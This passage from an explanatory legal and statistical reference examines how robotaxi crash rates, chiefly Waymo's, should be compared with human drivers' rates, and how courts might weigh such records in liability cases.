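Injuries and airbag deployments leave less to judgement. Towing is a poor measure of severity, because operators tow a robotaxi that cannot resume driving itself, however light the damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. If a tow on either side makes a crash count as serious, automated vehicles seem to have about ten times the human share of serious reversing crashes, but they have none if tows of the automated car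 are ignored.

The two rates must also use the same unit. A fleet's record counts its own vehicles that crashed, whereas national statistics often count crashes, most of which involve two or more vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles should be compared with the second figure, which makes its rate lower than that of human drivers. Comparing it with the first would make its rate look higher. The 2018 figure given earlier, 208 crashes per 100 million miles, also counts crashes, so it can't be compared directly with a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles.

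### Matching the roads

Some roads are much more dangerous per mile than others, and an automated system may use only the easier ones. In this invented example, people and a system each drive 100 million miles.

| Road type | Human miles | Human crashes | Human rate per million miles | System miles | System crashes | System rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeways | 50 million | 50 | 1 | 80 million | 120 | 1.5 |
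| Suburban roads | 30 million | 90 | 3 | 20 million | 80 | 4 |
| City streets | 20 million | 260 | 13 | 0 | 0 | None |
| All roads | 100 million | 400 | 4 | 100 million | 200 | 2 |

Overall, the system crashes half as often as people do, so it would pass the tests that Geistfeld, Abbott and Diamantis propose if a court applied them to the overall rates. But it crashes 50 per cent more often than people do on freeways, and a third more often on suburban roads. Its overall rate is lower only because it never drives in the city, where people have 260 of their 400 crashes.

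To correct for this, we take the human rate on each type of road and weight it by the miles the system drives there:

matched human baseline = (80 × 1 + 20 × 3) ÷ 100 = 1.4 crashes per million miles

People driving the system's routes would have had 140 crashes, so the system has caused 60 more than they would.

Matching can also help a maker. Robotaxis do much of their driving in dense city centres, where people crash more per mile than in the surrounding suburbs, so a citywide average would be too strict a baseline. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a web page on which the company publishes its results, describes a finer form of matching that divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by how much Waymo drives there. The human figures also exclude freeways and cover only passenger vehicles.

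Time of day is harder to match, because the available figures for human mileage are yearly averages. People crash more per mile late at night, so a baseline averaged over all hours may be too strict for a taxi service that works late. In the IIHS study, 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. More night driving by Waymo could explain the difference, but checking this would require mileage for each hour.

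### Crashes that nobody reported

NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes. To allow for these, one divides the recorded number by the share that people do report:

estimated crashes = recorded crashes ÷ (1 − share unreported)

If police had recorded 272 injury crashes, the estimate would be 272 ÷ 0.68, or 400. This correction raises the human rate by 47 per cent, which makes any AI system look better by comparison, so it needs good evidence. The estimate that police records miss 32 per cent of injury crashes is national and draws on police records, insurance data and a telephone survey. Waymo uses it but acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities and that the estimate's margin of error is hard to calculate.

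The correction for property damage is even less certain. Waymo's page gives the unreported share as 60 per cent in one place and 69.7 per cent in another. The first figure would multiply the number of recorded human crashes by 2.5 and the second by 3.3.

Teoh and colleagues leave the human count alone and instead remove the automated crashes that a person would not have reported. Adjusting either count is reasonable, but a study that adjusted both would correct for human underreporting twice, in the AI system's favour.

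### All crashes, or only those the system caused

Waymo counts a crash regardless of fault if something touched its car and the car was not legally parked. Police records also leave out vehicles that nothing touched, so the two counts are comparable. But neither count includes a robotaxi that makes one car swerve into another without being hit itself.

A count of all crashes suits a legislator who wants to know whether the roads are getting safer. It also includes crashes involving a robotaxi that keeps braking for no visible reason, an example from Koopman and Widen. A count of only the crashes the system caused is closer to the test in negligence law.

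A maker that counts only the crashes its cars caused must also count only the crashes human drivers caused. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so if one driver is to blame for each crash, drivers cause about 56 per cent of the crashes they are in. Comparing the crashes a fleet caused with all the crashes human drivers were in would therefore make the fleet look nearly twice as good as it is.

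Someone must also decide who caused each crash. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes, but they had to rely on the companies' accounts, which can be misleading. Jang checked 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other party. The language model's classifications, based on the written descriptions, matched those records in only seven crashes.

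Rear-end crashes allow a simpler check that requires no mileage data. Each crash between two human drivers involves one striking car and one struck car, so the ratio of striking to struck across all human drivers is exactly 1. For automated vehicles, Jang found a ratio of 0.12, or about one crash as the striking car for every eight as the struck car. But sudden braking would also lower this ratio, because it leads other drivers to hit the automated car more often. Teoh and colleagues used Waymo's mileage to measure the two kinds of crash separately. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other cars 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often. The second figure is based on only 13 crashes, but it does not support the worry about sudden braking, at least for Waymo.

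### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, those rates give about 182 crashes for Waymo and 1,023 for human drivers. Waymo also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death. The company does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

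Waymo's own researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered 7.1 million miles and found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, 80 per cent below the human baseline. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. The human figures come from state police records and mileage data for the places where Waymo operates.

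The gap between Waymo's cars and human drivers varies greatly by crash type. In the latest data, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. Those 88 are nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes, although in the IIHS study its cars were mostly the ones hit.

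The IIHS study, the main independent check, found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. But the agreement is partly luck, because the two human baselines differ greatly in one city. The table shows human injury crashes per million miles. The last column removes Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, which the IIHS did not make.

| City | IIHS baseline | Waymo's baseline | Waymo's baseline without the correction |
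|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

Without the correction, the baselines nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is still more than three times as high as that of Teoh and colleagues. The main reason is probably that the two baselines cover different areas. Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo drove mostly within San Francisco during their study. Waymo's baseline gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive most.

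This matters because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,023 crashes that Waymo expects of human drivers. If we replace Waymo's baseline for the city with the IIHS one, corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's advantage there falls from 90 to 64 per cent, and its overall advantage falls from 82 to 71 per cent. If we also remove the correction in every city, the overall advantage falls to 57 per cent. That figure understates Waymo's advantage, because Waymo reports minor injuries that people might not, and the IIHS baseline is probably too low for the city centre.

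On these figures, Waymo's cars are between 2.3 and 5.6 times as safe as the average driver. That meets Geistfeld's factor of two even on the assumptions least favorable to Waymo, but not the tenfold standard that Families for Safe Streets wants. Waymo would meet the tenfold standard if it covered only serious injuries and deaths, where the company's rate is about a twentieth of the human rate. A statute that required cars to be "ten times safer" without naming the harm would therefore leave it unclear whether Waymo complied.

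For crashes of all severities, Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's rate 76 per cent below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent below in San Francisco. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the gap, and the IIHS figures give that some support. In the San Francisco area, 53 per cent of recorded human crashes involved an injury or death, compared with 44 per cent in Los Angeles, where the same state reporting rules apply. Police around San Francisco may record a smaller share of minor crashes, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are.

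### Empty cars

Robotaxis often drive empty, with no occupants who could be hurt in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty robotaxi. About 81 per cent of those caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent when the robotaxi had people inside.

Across all companies, Jang found an injury in 28 per cent of the more serious driverless crashes and in 66 per cent of comparable human ones. Excluding empty cars raises the driverless figure to 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about two fifths of the gap.

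Waymo replies that its injury count includes pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Waymo's advantage is just as large for airbag deployments as for injuries, so empty cars cannot explain most of it.

Whether to adjust for empty trips depends on what the rate is used for. Putting fewer people at risk benefits the public, unless the empty trips add much traffic. But it doesn't show that the software drives carefully, so a court judging the software's driving should prefer rates of airbag deployments or of injuries to people outside the car. Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. The IIHS study couldn't confirm the figure for cyclists, because it had only three cyclist crashes of any severity, slightly more than human drivers would have had.

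### The insurance claims

The insurance study described at the start of this reference uses liability claims instead. Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, supplied the human baseline, and Waymo's staff worked on the study and published it. The study counts a claim if it has led, or will probably lead, to a payment, which is a rough sign that the driver was at least partly responsible. The claim count is therefore closer to a count of crashes the driver caused than Waymo's own figures are, and it does not depend on whether anyone called the police.

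Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims and 88 per cent fewer property damage claims than the general driving population. The study also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which often have features such as automatic emergency braking. Against this group, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims and 86 per cent fewer property damage claims. The risk subsidy that Koopman and Widen describe, in which newer cars make the software look safer than it is, therefore seems to explain little of Waymo's record.

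Which human drivers are used for comparison may matter more. Trained drivers who drove Waymo's cars manually for 14.4 million miles had 0.55 injury claims per million miles, against a baseline of 1.01. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that professional drivers would set a higher standard than the general public.

A paid claim is still an imperfect sign of fault, since insurers settle some doubtful claims to avoid the cost of a trial. Outsiders also cannot repeat the study without the insurer's data.

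### Cruise and Tesla

Waymo's results can't be applied to other companies. In San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise crashed significantly more often. Cruise also did worse than automated cars with a human supervisor on board. A court that accepted "driverless cars are safer than people" as a general fact would have wrongly treated Cruise's cars as safer than human drivers because of Waymo's record.

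Federal crash data can mislead researchers because companies describe their driverless cars differently. Waymo describes its cars as having no operator, while Cruise described its own as having a remote one. Jang found that selecting only crashes with no operator produces a sample that is 99.8 per cent Waymo.

Tesla's comparisons have drawn more criticism because they skip several of the steps above. Its safety report for the first quarter of 2025 listed one crash for every 7.4 million miles driven with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, compared with roughly one every 700,000 miles for the average American driver. But Tesla counted mainly crashes serious enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint, while the national figure includes many milder ones. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on freeways, as in the invented example, and Teslas are newer than the average car. A human also supervises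 Autopilot, so Tesla's figure measures the combined performance of the driver and the system.

In Tesla's favour, it counted crashes in which Autopilot switched off up to five seconds before impact, and it did not exclude crashes that were someone else's fault. The five-second rule answers the suspicion that Tesla hid crashes by handing control back at the last moment, but not the complaint about roads. Autopilot was the driver-assistance feature in the Goodall study mentioned earlier, and its apparent advantage disappeared once he adjusted for road type and drivers' ages.

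### Who should hold the data

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that data from millions of miles should count for more than a single viral video. Outsiders cannot apply that advice to most companies, because no national rule requires companies to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, since the others publish little or nothing. Even for Waymo, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* had to estimate the miles driven during its study period from totals the company occasionally announced.

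Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage in a standard form, broken down by month, place and whether a human was supervising. They also want NHTSA to mark one main record for each crash, because duplicates had turned the 977 incidents in their data into 1,692 records. They would bar companies from blacking out an entire crash description, as some have done. NHTSA fixed part of the problem in June 2025, when it raised the damage threshold for reports, bringing it closer to the one for human drivers.

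Waymo publishes more than the law requires. Anyone can download its list of crashes and its mileage in each small area, and repeat the calculation. But this checks only the arithmetic, because Waymo supplies the mileage and most of the facts about each crash. Companies do not always report fully. In 2024 NHTSA announced a settlement with Cruise, which had not fully reported the crash in which its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

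It would make sense for the regulator to hold both the crash reports and the mileage records, and for an auditor the company does not choose to check samples of them. The auditor could compare reported miles with the cars' odometers, and reported crashes with police records and insurance claims. An injured person usually has a reason to file a claim whether or not the company reports the crash, so a crash that appears in the claims but not in the company's reports would be worth investigating.

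An audit is most needed under a rule like Diamantis's, where the plaintiff would probably have to prove the rate. Under Abbott's rule, a court could refuse to accept a rate that nobody outside the company has been able to check.

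## Deciding whether a difference in rates is real

A fleet can have a low crash rate because it was lucky, even if an auditor has checked every crash and every mile. Before relying on a difference between two rates, a court or regulator needs to know how often chance alone would produce it.

### Counting rare events

The usual tool is the Poisson distribution, which suits events that are rare, independent of one another and equally likely in every mile. If we expect μ crashes over some distance, the probability of exactly k crashes is

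P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × ... × 1.

Suppose human drivers cause 4 injury crashes per million miles, and a new fleet has 10 in its first 5 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance, so μ is 20. The probabilities of 0 through 10 crashes add up to 0.011. A fleet no safer than human drivers would do this well only about 1 per cent of the time, so luck is a poor explanation.

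If the fleet had driven only 1 million miles and had 2 crashes, its rate would still be half the human rate. But a fleet no safer than human drivers would have 2 or fewer crashes 24 per cent of the time, so luck could plausibly explain the lower rate.

A percentage means little without the counts behind it. Kalra (2017) gave the US Congress an example in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Federal investigators had reported that Teslas with Autopilot had 40 per cent fewer airbag crashes than earlier Teslas without it, but they did not report how far either group had driven. Kalra pointed out that without those distances, nobody could tell whether Autopilot made the cars safer.

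Even when luck is an unlikely explanation, the size of the difference may be uncertain. At the usual 95 per cent level, ten crashes in 5 million miles are compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 3.7 per million miles. The fleet might be only 8 per cent safer than human drivers, so this record does not show that it meets Geistfeld's factor of two.

These calculations treat the human rate as known. Ignoring chance variation in that rate matters little, because human drivers cover so many miles. In Waymo's example, which uses 34 of its own airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles, adding human data beyond 100 million miles barely narrows the uncertainty. But more miles don't correct a biased baseline, so they wouldn't resolve the doubts about unreported crashes and San Francisco's human crash rate.

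The assumption of independence is less secure for a fleet than for human drivers, because all its cars may run the same software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) covers the case where an assessor doubts that one mile's outcome is independent of the next. In a simple example, each software fault causes five crashes before the maker finds it. The fleet's 10 crashes are then two clusters, compared with the four expected at the human rate. If the fleet's true rate matched the human one, a result this low would occur by chance 24 per cent of the time, rather than the 1 per cent calculated for independent crashes.

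### How far a fleet must drive to prove anything about deaths

Deaths are so rare that a fleet may have none. If the expected number of deaths is μ, the probability of none is e^(−μ), which falls to 5 per cent when μ is about 3. If human drivers cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, they would cause 3 in 250 million miles. Driving 250 million miles without a death is therefore enough to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that a fleet is no worse than human drivers. Concluding that it is twice as safe requires ruling out a rate of 0.6 per 100 million miles, which takes 500 million miles without a death.

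| Confidence level | Miles without a death to show the fleet is no worse | Miles without a death to show it is twice as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58 million | 116 million |
| 75% | 116 million | 231 million |
| 95% | 250 million | 500 million |
| 99% | 384 million | 768 million |

This reasoning about driverless cars goes back to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the 2013 human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2016.

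That is the most favourable case, because a large enough fleet will eventually kill someone. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that its death rate is below the human rate if it is really 20 per cent lower. The answer is about 5 billion miles for an even chance of success at 95 per cent confidence, and 11 billion for an 80 per cent chance. If the fleet were only 5 per cent safer, it would need 215 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before putting cars on sale. (The zero-death calculation has since entered an international standard for road vehicles, ISO 21448, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains.)

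Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are almost exactly the distance in RAND's first calculation, but the company drove most of them while running a taxi service. Kalra had told Congress that proof would become much easier once the cars were in wide use, and it has for crashes that cause serious injury or death. Waymo had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a 95 per cent reduction that luck cannot plausibly explain.

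It is harder to tell from deaths alone whether the difference is real. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 3.3 deaths over Waymo's distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 4 per cent chance of no deaths and a 16 per cent chance of at most one. A single death would therefore leave it unclear, at the 95 per cent level, whether Waymo's death rate is lower than the human rate.

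More driving could settle the question fairly soon if the true difference is large. If Waymo's death rate were 80 per cent below the human one, 525 million miles would give it an 87 per cent chance of showing that its rate was lower. At its early 2026 pace of roughly 100 million miles every six months, it would reach that distance during 2027. This calculation uses a national death rate, though, and the rate on the city streets where Waymo drives may differ. A company with a few million miles can't show anything about deaths from its record alone.

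### What "more likely than not" requires

The 50 per cent row of the table is a poor match for the civil standard of proof (more likely than not). A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would complete those 58 million miles without a death, and so pass the test, half the time. According to Kalra and Paddock, the car industry sometimes uses the 50 per cent level for components.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95 per cent confidence means a fleet with an accident rate above the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of a record as good as the one observed. It does not mean that the fleet is 95 per cent likely to be safe. To find out how likely the fleet is to be safe, which is what a civil court wants to know, the court needs Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability and updates it using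 the evidence.

Suppose a court assumes that the new fleet has either the human rate of 4 injury crashes per million miles or half that rate, and initially thinks the two equally likely. The fleet then has two crashes in its first million miles. The probability of that is 27 per cent at the lower rate and 15 per cent at the higher one, so the probability that the fleet has the lower rate is now 27 ÷ (27 + 15), or about 65 per cent. This meets the civil standard of proof, although the same record would fail the conventional 95 per cent test. If the fleet instead had 10 crashes in 5 million miles, the probability that it has the lower rate would be 96 per cent.

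The starting probability matters most when there is little data. If the court had initially given the lower rate a probability of only 25 per cent, 2 crashes in a million miles would raise it to 38 per cent, and the maker would lose. Ten crashes in 5 million miles would raise it to 88 per cent, and the maker would win with either starting probability.

Zhao and colleagues offer a cautious way to choose the starting point. The assessor states one limited belief, such as being 90 per cent sure that the fleet has met its engineering target, and the method makes all other assumptions as unfavourable to the fleet as possible. Suppose the target is a hundredth of the human death rate. By their formula, an assessor who begins 90 per cent sure that the fleet has met it needs 63 million miles without a death to become 95 per cent sure that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. One who begins 50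 per cent sure needs 248 million, and one who begins 10 per cent sure needs 433 million.

A maker would like the court to start at 90 per cent. But a single death would raise the 63 million miles to about 1.4 billion, using the paper's illustrative figure for the lowest death rate any car could achieve. The method is probably more useful for showing a judge how much the result depends on the starting belief than for deciding a case.

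The right level of proof also depends on what each mistake costs. If wrongly clearing a dangerous fleet costs A and wrongly condemning a safe one costs B, the court should clear the fleet when the probability that it is safe exceeds

A ÷ (A + B)

If wrongly clearing a fleet and wrongly faulting it do equal harm, the threshold is 50 per cent. A threshold of 95 per cent makes sense only if wrongly clearing it does 19 times as much harm.

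For a regulator deciding whether to allow a fleet on the road, the harms from the two possible mistakes may be much closer than that. Human drivers have 400 crashes a year in the running example, so allowing a fleet that would have 500 leads to 100 extra crashes a year, as does banning a fleet that would have 300. Kalra and Paddock suspected that people would worry less about banning the safer fleet, although that also leads to avoidable injuries.

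Schneier's December 2025 blog post *AI vs. Human Drivers* presents two opposed comparisons with drug trials. A neurosurgeon notes that doctors end a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. Someone who co-wrote a book on driverless cars replies that so many deaths would have halted a drug trial. The first comparison seems only partly better to me. Deaths in a trial mean little until someone compares them with deaths among untreated patients, but trial patients, unlike pedestrians, have agreed to take part.

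In a lawsuit for damages, a mistake moves money from one side to the other. Under an all-or-nothing rule like Diamantis's, wrongly clearing the 500-crash fleet leaves injured people with $100 million of losses, and wrongly condemning the 300-crash fleet costs its maker $60 million. The formula then gives a threshold of about 63 per cent. The threshold would be somewhat higher if we also counted how much harder it usually is for an injured person to bear a loss than for a company.

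When data are thin, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. Suppose a new fleet has 6 injury crashes in its first million miles, where human drivers would have had 4. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have 6 or more 21 per cent of the time. If the court requires conventional statistical significance, the plaintiff cannot prove that the fleet is worse, and the maker cannot prove that it is better. So the maker would escape liability under Diamantis's rule if the plaintiff has the burden, but would face strict liability under Abbott's.

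The maker holds the records and decides how much to test before carrying passengers, and both are reasons to give it the burden of proof. The drawback is that a newcomer would face harsher liability than an established company with equally good software. A legislature could reduce this problem by applying the act test, which needs no crash rate, until a fleet has driven enough miles.

For licensing, Kalra and Paddock mention a non-inferiority test, which a fleet passes by showing it is at most slightly worse than human drivers. By their formula, a 10 per cent margin would cut the 11 billion miles in their example to about 5 billion. The requirement for injuries would fall from 161 million miles to about 71 million, which a large taxi service can drive in months.

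Any threshold should be set before the results come in. A maker might plan to drive 250 million miles without a death, but have one death and then extend the test to 395 million miles, the distance at which one death would have been acceptable from the start. A fleet no safer than human drivers would pass the original test 5 per cent of the time, but nearly 8 per cent with that extension and over 9 per cent with a second extension. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* rules out such extensions under conventional testing for this reason. Plaintiffs can exploit the same effect by checking a fleet's figures every quarter and suing after a bad quarter.

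### When the software changes

All these calculations assume the fleet's crash rate stays the same while the miles accumulate. But a maker may change the software several times before a fleet has driven 250 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* treats each release as a sudden change in the risk an insurer covers, unlike the slow changes in a population of human drivers.

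Suppose the fleet in the running example had 100 injury crashes in 100 million miles on its old software, and then 5 in its first 2 million miles on a new version. At the old rate, we would expect 2 crashes in those 2 million miles, and would see 5 or more about 5 per cent of the time. The table shows three estimates of the new version's crash rate.

| Method | Calculation | Crashes per million miles |
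|---|---|---|
| Pool all versions | 105 ÷ 102 | 1.03 |
| Use the new version alone | 5 ÷ 2 | 2.5, but anywhere from 0.8 to 5.8 is plausible |
| Count the old record as if it covered only 5 million miles | (5 + 5) ÷ (5 + 2) | 1.43 |

Pooling hides a possible serious decline, because the old miles outnumber the new ones fifty to one. Waymo still pools nearly all its driverless miles. It explains that splitting them by version would leave too little data in each group, and that recent driving makes up a growing share of the total. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the company's effect on road safety so far, but the pooled rate is weaker evidence about the version involved in a particular recent crash.

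Using only the new version's data avoids this problem but discards nearly everything the maker has learned. Even so, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) favours some fresh road testing for every version. It casts doubt on using data from earlier versions to support a reliability claim about machine-learning software, because nobody can explain how the software works in enough detail to show what an update has left unchanged.

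The third row is a simple Bayesian compromise. The right discount for the old record depends on how much earlier updates changed the crash rate. The old miles should count for much more than 5 million if a dozen updates made little difference, and for less than 5 million if one of them doubled the rate.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing* uses a more elaborate version of this method on 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026. The crashes involved three software versions, two of which had few crashes, so the model pulls their estimates towards the overall average. The paper also uses imaginary services in new cities to show how new evidence changes an estimate. Three crashes in the first million miles would raise Miami's estimate from 0.68 to 2.13 crashes per million miles, but Denver's only from 0.98 to 1.76, because Denver's starting estimate was less uncertain. A new software version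 could be treated in the same way as a new city.

Zhao and colleagues suggest another reason to keep some of the old data. If a simple safety system, separate from the machine learning, prevents most crashes, and an update doesn't change that system, the overall crash rate may stay roughly constant. They would not assume this after a thorough retraining or a move to another country.

Simulation can test a new version before it carries anyone. The maker can replay old crashes, or run the software in what Kalra calls shadow mode, where it makes decisions while a person or an older version drives. A large fleet could gather evidence this way in weeks. But nobody sees what would have happened if the new software had been driving. If the old version braked and the new one would not have, the engineers must estimate how other drivers would have reacted and whether there would have been a crash.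 Simulation is therefore better at finding specific faults than at estimating a crash rate.

Detailed records make all these methods more reliable. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether to let a car carry out its plan or to intervene. In their example, the monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. They found that if a log records errors without their type, even an assessor who tries to interpret it cautiously can be dangerously optimistic. A useful record for a court would give the software version and the type of error for every failure.

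### Disasters too rare to appear in the record

A single fault or cyberattack can also affect every car in a fleet at once, a kind of accident that human drivers do not face. Suppose such an event would injure 5,000 people and happen on average once every 10 years. That is 500 injuries a year, more than the 300 a year that the fleet in the running example prevents. Yet the fleet would have a 61 per cent chance of getting through its first five years without such an event, and during that time it would appear four times as safe as human drivers.

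Driving more miles each year does not solve this problem, because such a disaster is a single event for the whole fleet. The relevant exposure is years of operation or the number of updates. Five years without a disaster show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that disasters happen less than about once every 20 months. Showing that they happen less than once every 10 years would take 30 years without one. At the same confidence level, 50 harmless updates still allow a chance of up to nearly 6 per cent that the next one will be disastrous. A fleet ten times as large would drive ten times as many miles, but its next bad update could also injure ten times as many people.

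A maker therefore needs other evidence that such a disaster is unlikely, and a way to limit the harm if it happens. In one method that Salako and Muhammad describe, the size of each stage of a deployment depends on the evidence from the stage before. If the maker sends an update to 1 per cent of its cars first, a fault that would have injured 5,000 people might injure about 50. Staged deployment will not stop an attacker who can reach every car at once, so a court or regulator would also need to examine how the maker controls access to the fleet.

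## Deciding one victim's claim when the overall record is good

Suppose a maker of self-driving cars has audited figures showing that its fleet crashes a quarter as often as human drivers. One of its cars turns across a cyclist's path and breaks her leg. She sues, and the maker offers its record as a defence. A court could use that record in four ways.

- It could end the case. Diamantis's rule has this effect, and so does Geistfeld's unless something malfunctioned. Casey calls a blanket safe harbour of this kind "fatally flawed".
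- It could create a presumption that the car drove carefully, which the cyclist would have to overcome with evidence about the crash. Florida already has a presumption like this for products that comply with government safety codes, but only where the code covers the aspect of the product that allegedly caused the harm.
- It could count as one piece of evidence, which the jury weighs alongside the sensor logs and the witnesses.
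- It could be irrelevant, as a motorist's clean licence is today.

### What a crash rate can prove about one crash

In the running example, an attentive human would have avoided 30 of the fleet's 100 crashes. Human drivers would have had 400 crashes, 300 of them through carelessness. So before a jury hears anything about the cyclist's crash, the chance that careless driving caused it is 30 per cent if a fleet car hit her and 75 per cent if a human driver did. This difference seems to be a reason to admit the record.

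But those percentages depend on the share of crashes that were avoidable, not on the crash rate. Another fleet could have the same rate, with 100 crashes over the same distance and 90 of them avoidable. The chance of carelessness in any one of its crashes would then be 90 per cent. A low rate means that crashes are rare, but it does not by itself help a jury decide why the cyclist's crash happened.

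A maker could offer the mix instead, although somebody would first have to judge every crash. Even then, the mix matters less as other evidence comes in. Suppose a witness testifies that the cyclist was in plain view, and that such testimony turns up in 90 per cent of careless crashes and 10 per cent of unavoidable ones. For a fleet car, the probability of carelessness becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79 per cent

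The last row of the table assumes a sensor log that points to carelessness in 99 per cent of careless crashes and 1 per cent of unavoidable ones.

| Evidence about the crash | Fleet car: chance of carelessness | Human driver: chance of carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 75% |
| Witness | 79% | 96% |
| Sensor log | 98% | Over 99% |

The record makes a large difference only when there is little other evidence, and driverless cars usually record a great deal.

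### Character, habit and accident history

American evidence law treats the records of people and products differently. Under Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party generally cannot use a person's character to prove how that person acted on a particular occasion. A motorist cannot defend a claim by calling friends to testify that she drives carefully. Rule 406 makes an exception for habit, meaning a regular response to a specific situation. If she has stopped at the same railway crossing every morning for ten years, a neighbour may testify to that.

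In product lawsuits, courts often admit evidence of other accidents. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025), from a lawsuit against Tesla, sets out the test that federal courts in that region apply. The other accidents must be substantially similar to the one in the case and not too remote in time, and their value as evidence must outweigh any prejudice or confusion. They can help to prove a defect, the size of the danger, or the maker's notice of it.

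The evidence rules on habit and product history suit software better than the rule on character. One version of a driving system will usually respond to the same situation in much the same way, so its past responses are good evidence of what it did this time. But this reasoning supports admitting only that version's record in similar situations. An average over every road and manoeuvre is more like character evidence, such as a friend's testimony that someone is a careful driver.

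If an injured person must show that earlier crashes resemble hers, the maker should have to show that its uneventful miles were driven in similar circumstances. Suppose the fleet's 100 million miles include 2 million turns across a cyclist's path, in which its cars hit 12 cyclists. Human drivers would have hit 4 in the same number of turns. The fleet's record on the turns that bear on the cyclist's claim is then three times as bad as that of human drivers, even though its overall record is four times as good. The comparison should also exclude miles driven on software versions that were not in use on the day of the crash, if enough data remain.

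### Benavides v. Tesla

The Florida lawsuit arose from a crash in Key Largo in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

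Autopilot needs a human supervisor, and McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely. Tesla argued that he was the sole cause, but Judge Beth Bloom disagreed that he necessarily was, partly because he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision, as Stempel (2025) reported. She sent the claims for defective design and failure to warn to the jury.

The plaintiffs wanted to tell the jury about other Autopilot crashes. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*, Judge Bloom told them to supply the details of each one, including the car's model, how its version of Autopilot differed from McGee's, whether Autopilot was on, and the type of collision. They gave full details of three. In one, in Japan, a Tesla sped up after the vehicle ahead moved aside, and failed to detect a stationary vehicle, a motorcycle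 and pedestrians. The plaintiffs argued that the drivers in the other two had relied on Autopilot too much. One of those drivers turned it on about ten seconds before his car hit a truck crossing the highway.

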